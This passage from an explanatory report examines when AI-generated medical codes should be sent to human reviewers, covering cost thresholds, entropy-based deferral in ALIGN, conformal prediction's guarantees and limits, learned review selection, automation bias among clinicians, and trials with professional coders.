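|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65% | 65 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 36% | 8 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 14% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7% | 0.2 |

The confidence scores worked well here, since the error rate fell at every step. But the underlying system was wrong roughly two thirds of the time, so a low error rate required people to review nearly everything.

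### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong code costs W on average, a review costs R, and reviewers get a share e of their codes wrong. If a code has a probability p of being right, releasing it without review has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Reviewing it costs R + eW. Releasing it is cheaper when

(1 − p)W < R + eW

Dividing by W and rearranging gives

p > 1 − e − R/W

If a wrong code costs $60 and a review costs $3, R/W is 0.05. With a perfect reviewer, the system should release a code without review only if its confidence is above 0.95. With a reviewer who errs 10% of the time, each review prevents fewer errors, so the threshold falls to 0.85 and more codes can skip review.

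For the ten codes above, releasing everything costs $180 and having a perfect reviewer check everything costs $30. A threshold of 80% costs $69, for three reviews and one wrong code. A threshold of 96% costs $21, for seven reviews.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The confidence scores are calibrated. If codes with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, releasing one has an expected cost of $12, not $3.
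- All wrong codes cost the same. In practice, one wrong digit may leave a payment unchanged while another forces the hospital to return money.
- Reviewers err equally often on all codes. But the codes they get are the hard ones. If they err on 30% of those, the threshold falls to 0.65.
- Each review costs the same. A coder who has already read a record for one doubtful code can check a second one cheaply.
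- There are enough reviewers. If there aren't, the hospital has to fix the number of reviews and start with the least certain codes.

### Coding drug names with ALIGN

*Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* reports one of the few deferral experiments on medical codes. The ALIGN system coded old data from 22 trials of rheumatoid arthritis and lupus treatments. It assigned drug names to ATC, a classification of medicines, and medical history terms to MedDRA, a dictionary that drug companies use for illnesses and side effects.

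ALIGN collects candidate codes from two search programs and a language model. The model then checks each candidate against its official description and discards those that don't fit. The remaining codes, along with "none of the above", become the options in a multiple-choice question. Because the model answers with a single letter, the probability of that letter serves as its confidence in the whole code.

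ALIGN computes the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p, to decide which cases need human review. Entropy is zero if one option has all the probability and highest if the options are equally likely. Two options at 95% and 5% have an entropy of 0.20, while two at 50% each have 0.69.

With GPT-4o mini, ALIGN was right for 87% to 90% of MedDRA terms at the most detailed level tested, about the same as a simpler search system. It was right for only 72% to 73% of ATC codes. The researchers simulated deferral only for ATC. When they deferred the 30% of cases with the highest entropy, accuracy rose to about 90%, and it rose most for uncommon drugs.

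The researchers counted deferred cases as correct when they calculated that 90%. Out of 100 drug names, the system deferred 30 and handled 70 alone. All ten remaining errors were among those 70, so its selective risk was about 14%. Deferring 30 names at random would have given an accuracy of about 81%, so entropy helped find the errors.

ALIGN's task was much easier than coding a hospital stay, which requires reading a long record and working out how many codes are needed. ALIGN received a drug name, sometimes with the dose and how the patient took it, and had to find one code.

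### Conformal prediction

ALIGN's researchers also describe conformal prediction, the method introduced earlier for giving a reviewer a list of possible codes, but they didn't test it. To make lists that contain the correct code 90% of the time, developers would follow these steps:

1. Collect cases with known codes that the model did not train on, for example 19 of them.
2. For each case, subtract the model's confidence in the correct code from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
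3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one at position (19 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 18th. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For each new case, list every code whose result would be 0.70 or lower, meaning that the model's confidence in it is at least 30%.

If the model assigns probabilities of 55% to I12.9, 35% to I12.0 and 10% to I10 for the patient with kidney disease, the list contains I12.9 and I12.0.

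*Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) gives the short proof that this works. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of landing in the first 18. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce long lists.

The 90% applies to all lists together, so if a hospital releases a code whenever it is the only one on the list, more than 10% of the released codes can be wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 cases get a single code and nine of those codes are wrong, while the other 40 cases get longer lists, one of which lacks the correct code. The correct code is then on 90 of the 100 lists, but 15% of the released codes are wrong.

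### Where the guarantee stops

The 90% is also an average, so accuracy can differ greatly between kinds of cases. If 80 of 100 cases involve common codes and their lists are always right, half the lists for the other 20 can be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Cauchois and colleagues found that standard methods tend to favor easy cases in this way. They developed a version whose threshold varies with the case, but nobody can guarantee 90% for every kind of case without strong assumptions about the data.

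The guarantee also averages over the different sets of labeled cases that developers might collect. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this makes it misleading for hospitals, which would usually set the threshold once and keep it. They classified images of colon tissue and set the threshold many times, using different small samples. The target was 90%, but with samples of ten images, 19% of the thresholds produced lists that included the correct label less than 85% of the time.

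The shortfall is that large because, with ten cases, the method takes the worst of the ten results as its threshold. There is about a 20% chance (0.85^10) that all ten come from the easiest 85% of cases, and the lists will then be right less than 85% of the time. With samples of 200, such large shortfalls disappeared.

A larger sample doesn't help if new cases differ from the old ones. A threshold set on records from September 2026 can't show how a model handles M72.21, which didn't exist until October. Moving a model to another hospital can have a similar effect. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, trained a model on records from one Taiwanese hospital. Its F1 was 78% on later records from that hospital and 64% at a second hospital. Some of the errors involved codes absent from the training data, such as Z86.16 (personal history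 of COVID-19).

The correct code must also be among the candidates. In the ALIGN experiment with GPT-4o mini, the candidate ATC codes included the correct one only 78% to 79% of the time, so a list drawn from them can't contain it 95% of the time, whatever the threshold.

Finally, the basic method assumes one correct code per case. For records that need several, Cauchois and colleagues build two sets. In 90% of cases, the inner set contains only required codes and the outer set contains every required code. A hospital could release the inner set and have a coder check the codes that appear only in the outer set. But a model that misses half of the required codes would need a very large outer set.

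### Which answers to send to a reviewer

A system can use more than confidence to decide which answers to release. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted orthopedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. Their system released an answer only if its confidence was high enough, the note contained supporting evidence, and the note's language triggered no warning. It released 72.3% of the answers, and 84.4% of those were right, compared with 71.5% of all answers. The 28% it held back therefore contained about 60% of the errors. Sorting notes into six broad categories is far simpler than choosing from a code list, but the check for evidence resembles what a coding auditor does.

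*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing cases for review. Cancer researchers number a patient's successive treatments, but it is often unclear whether a change of drugs starts a new line of treatment or continues the old one. GPT-5 mini made this decision for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose treatments clinicians had already numbered. It got 7% of the decisions wrong, but patients averaged almost six decisions each, so around 30% of patients had at least one error.

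The researchers simulated a review in rounds. After each round, their method estimated how likely the model was to be wrong on each kind of decision:

(x + 4q) / (n + 4)

The estimated chance that clinicians would overturn a decision starts from how consistently they treat that kind of drug change, and is then adjusted using how many similar decisions they have reviewed and how many of those they overturned. If the starting estimate is 10% and nobody has reviewed a similar decision, it stays at 10%. If clinicians have overturned three out of six, it rises to 34%. The next round of review covers the patients whose decisions are least likely to all be right.

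The table shows how many patients clinicians had to review before only 5% of the whole group had an uncorrected error.

| How patients were chosen | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 82% |
| Model's stated confidence | 62% |
| Estimates from earlier reviews | 45% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 30% |

Stated confidence did poorly because the model rated 96% of its decisions 8 or higher out of 10. Patients with long treatment histories therefore came first for review, whether or not the model's decisions about them were doubtful.

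In real use, nobody would know when the error rate had reached 5%, so reviewers would have to rely on an estimate. Estimates from earlier reviews were cautious. They typically didn't fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients, by which point the true rate was about 2%. An estimate based on stated confidence didn't reach 5% until they had reviewed 84%. The saving is still large, but the 45% figure is too optimistic as a workload forecast.

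As in coding, the model applied written rules to a patient's history and made several decisions per patient, but each decision was a yes or no, and the history was already a structured list of drugs. A coding department could use the same formula by counting how often auditors overturn each code, though rare codes would have very few reviews to learn from.

### Predicting what a human will correct

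Bookkeeping is closer to medical coding in another way, because the categories come from a fixed list and staff routinely confirm or correct a model's suggestions. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) analyzed 541,621 such checks at an accounting software company. Reviewers had accepted the model's categories 71% of the time.

The researchers trained a second program to predict which answers a human would accept. It used the model's confidence, how unusual the amount was, and how often reviewers had accepted earlier answers for the same vendor, category and business. On businesses new to it, its AUROC was 84.5%, compared with 66.2% for the model's confidence alone.

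They then simulated sending 20% of transactions to people for review. When the model's confidence was used to select them, 36.3% of the answers that people had corrected would have gone through without review. With the predictor, 29.1% would have, a smaller improvement than the AUROC suggests. The published rates imply that about 12% of the automatically accepted answers would have been wrong using the model's confidence, and about 9.5% using the predictor.

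Many errors fell in the lowest 20% of the model's confidence scores, yet the scores ranked answers poorly overall. Both can be true only if, in the remaining 80%, most errors had higher confidence than most correct answers. A simple threshold can't catch those confident errors.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a test of a rule trained to choose which doubtful cases a small model should pass to a larger one. The rule did no better than the small model's own top probability, with any difference below half a percentage point. The larger model could correct the small one on only a few cases, so the rule had little to learn from. Hospitals would gain more from a trained rule if past audits showed a clear pattern in which codes people change.

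### When every answer agrees

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often this happens. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each medical exam question eight times. On one set of questions, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and 100 of these (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The eight answers came from a single model, so the study doesn't show how often different models agree on the same error.

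A threshold based on agreement cannot separate right from wrong unanimous answers, because they all have the highest possible score. The researchers searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Across three question sets, the model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones, so most of the wrong answers stayed the same.

Wang, Wang and Yang combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. They then chose a threshold with a method called Learn-then-Test, which uses labeled questions to find the highest coverage at which the error rate is no higher than a stated limit, with a chosen level of confidence. The limit applies to the released answers, which is what a hospital would want to control. It also holds for the one threshold that the hospital uses, and Kladny and colleagues exempt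 the method from their criticism.

With an error limit of 15%, the system could release 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9% of those released were wrong. With about twice as many labeled questions, it could release 89%. A stricter limit of 10% reduced that share to 22%. The researchers found no acceptable threshold when they pooled two question sets, because the sets had different error rates.

Searching for contrary evidence could help when a model always codes hypertension as I10, because the guidelines include the rule for using I12 when the patient also has kidney disease.

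### Do reviewers catch what they receive?

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use a system that sometimes defers. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat patients in written cases based on real hospital records. Each patient had severe breathing trouble from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or a combination of these, so clinicians had to make three separate decisions.

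Clinicians first worked alone. Half of them then saw an AI prediction for every condition, while the others saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm. On the conditions where the AI's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the predictions.

Hiding the predictions recovered part of that loss. But clinicians left conditions untreated significantly more often when they saw the deferral message than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so a poor choice of cases didn't cause the harm.

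Simulations like the one for ALIGN assume that people decide as well after a deferral as they would alone, or even that they decide perfectly. This experiment contradicts both assumptions, although treating a patient in a survey differs from coding a record. By analogy, a coder who sees that the software has withheld a code may take this as a hint that the code isn't needed.

Training may not prevent automation bias. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had taken a course on AI.

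Reviewers who see the model's code usually keep it if it is right, so the main thing to add to the cost formula is d, the share of wrong codes they catch. A review then saves (1 − p) × d × W on average and costs R, so it is worthwhile when p < 1 − R/(dW). With the earlier costs, the threshold is 0.95 for a reviewer who catches every wrong code and 0.90 for one who catches half.

The number of remaining errors changes much more. The table applies both kinds of reviewer to the three studies, with figures per 100 answers. An answer counts as wrong if a person corrected it.

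| Study | Sent for review | Wrong at first | Left if reviewers catch all | Left if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN, drug names | 30 | 27 | 10 | 19 |
| Ali and colleagues, orthopedic notes | 28 | 29 | 11 | 20 |
| Sinha and Pandey, bookkeeping | 20 | 26 | 8 | 17 |

With reviewers who catch half, review removes only about a third of the errors.

Managers can't easily tell which reviewers are careful. Sinha and Pandey studied bookkeepers who rarely changed their own decisions. Colleagues later let 99.2% of one group's corrections stand, but only 5.2% of another's. The researchers had sorted people into the groups by this measure, which exaggerates the contrast. However, a score based on speed and consistency rated the 5.2% group higher. To find out which reviewers are careful, a hospital would need to have a second coder recheck some of the reviewed codes.

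### Trials with professional coders

*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) describes a crossover trial of Easy-ICD, a tool that suggests five to seven codes for each note and lets the coder choose. Fifteen participants in Norway and Sweden each coded ten long notes and ten short ones, using the tool for one set but not for the other.

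| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes, median time | 270 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Long notes, accuracy | 62% | 67% |
| Short notes, median time | 102 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Short notes, accuracy | 60% | 70% |

The study reports a 46% time saving on long notes and no significant change on short ones. Accuracy rose on both, but neither gain was statistically significant. For long notes, the data are consistent with anything from an 11-point loss in accuracy to a 20-point gain.

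The time saving may come partly from who was in each group. All the notes were in Swedish, but six of the nine people who coded the long notes without the tool were Norwegian, while five of the six who used the tool were Swedish. The mostly Swedish group was also faster on the short notes, which it coded without the tool.

Easy-ICD also covers only 415 codes for digestive diseases. One senior coder decided the correct answers, discussing hard cases with a colleague. The tool made suggestions for every note and didn't defer any. The software logged which suggestions people accepted, but the researchers didn't report how often people accepted a wrong one.

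Dai and colleagues ran a larger trial during routine work at the first Taiwanese hospital. Ten certified coders coded 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks, switching between manual coding and three AI models. They coded faster with each model than without AI.

That speed doesn't show that the coders checked the suggestions well. The biggest time saving came from a model with an F1 of only 53% on the trial's records, and even a model with an F1 of 22% saved time. Dai and colleagues state that accuracy did not drop, but their main results compare the ways of working only on time and satisfaction. The models' scores may also be too high, because coders had often chosen the codes in the answer key after seeing a model's suggestions.

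The trial ended early because Taiwan switched to a new version of ICD-10-CM. A switch like this would also interrupt any deferral system that relies on past reviews, because its thresholds and record of corrections would be for the old codes.

### Codes that never reach the reviewer

Deferral sorts the codes that a model has written, so it can't flag a code that the model left out. The best language model trained for coding, described earlier, found 55 of every 100 required codes and added 32 that were not in the answer key. If reviewers deleted all 32, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 55% and F1 would reach only 71%. Reviewers might add some missing codes when they correct wrong ones, for example by replacing I10 with I12.9. But if the model left out depression or a history of smoking, no flagged code would prompt reviewers to add it.

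Because a classifier scores every code on its list, a hospital can ask a coder to check codes that scored just below the threshold for assignment, as well as assigned codes with low confidence. With a language model, someone has to read the record to find missing codes. If a hospital has coders do this for a random sample of records, including those where the model was confident about every code, it can at least estimate how many codes the model misses.
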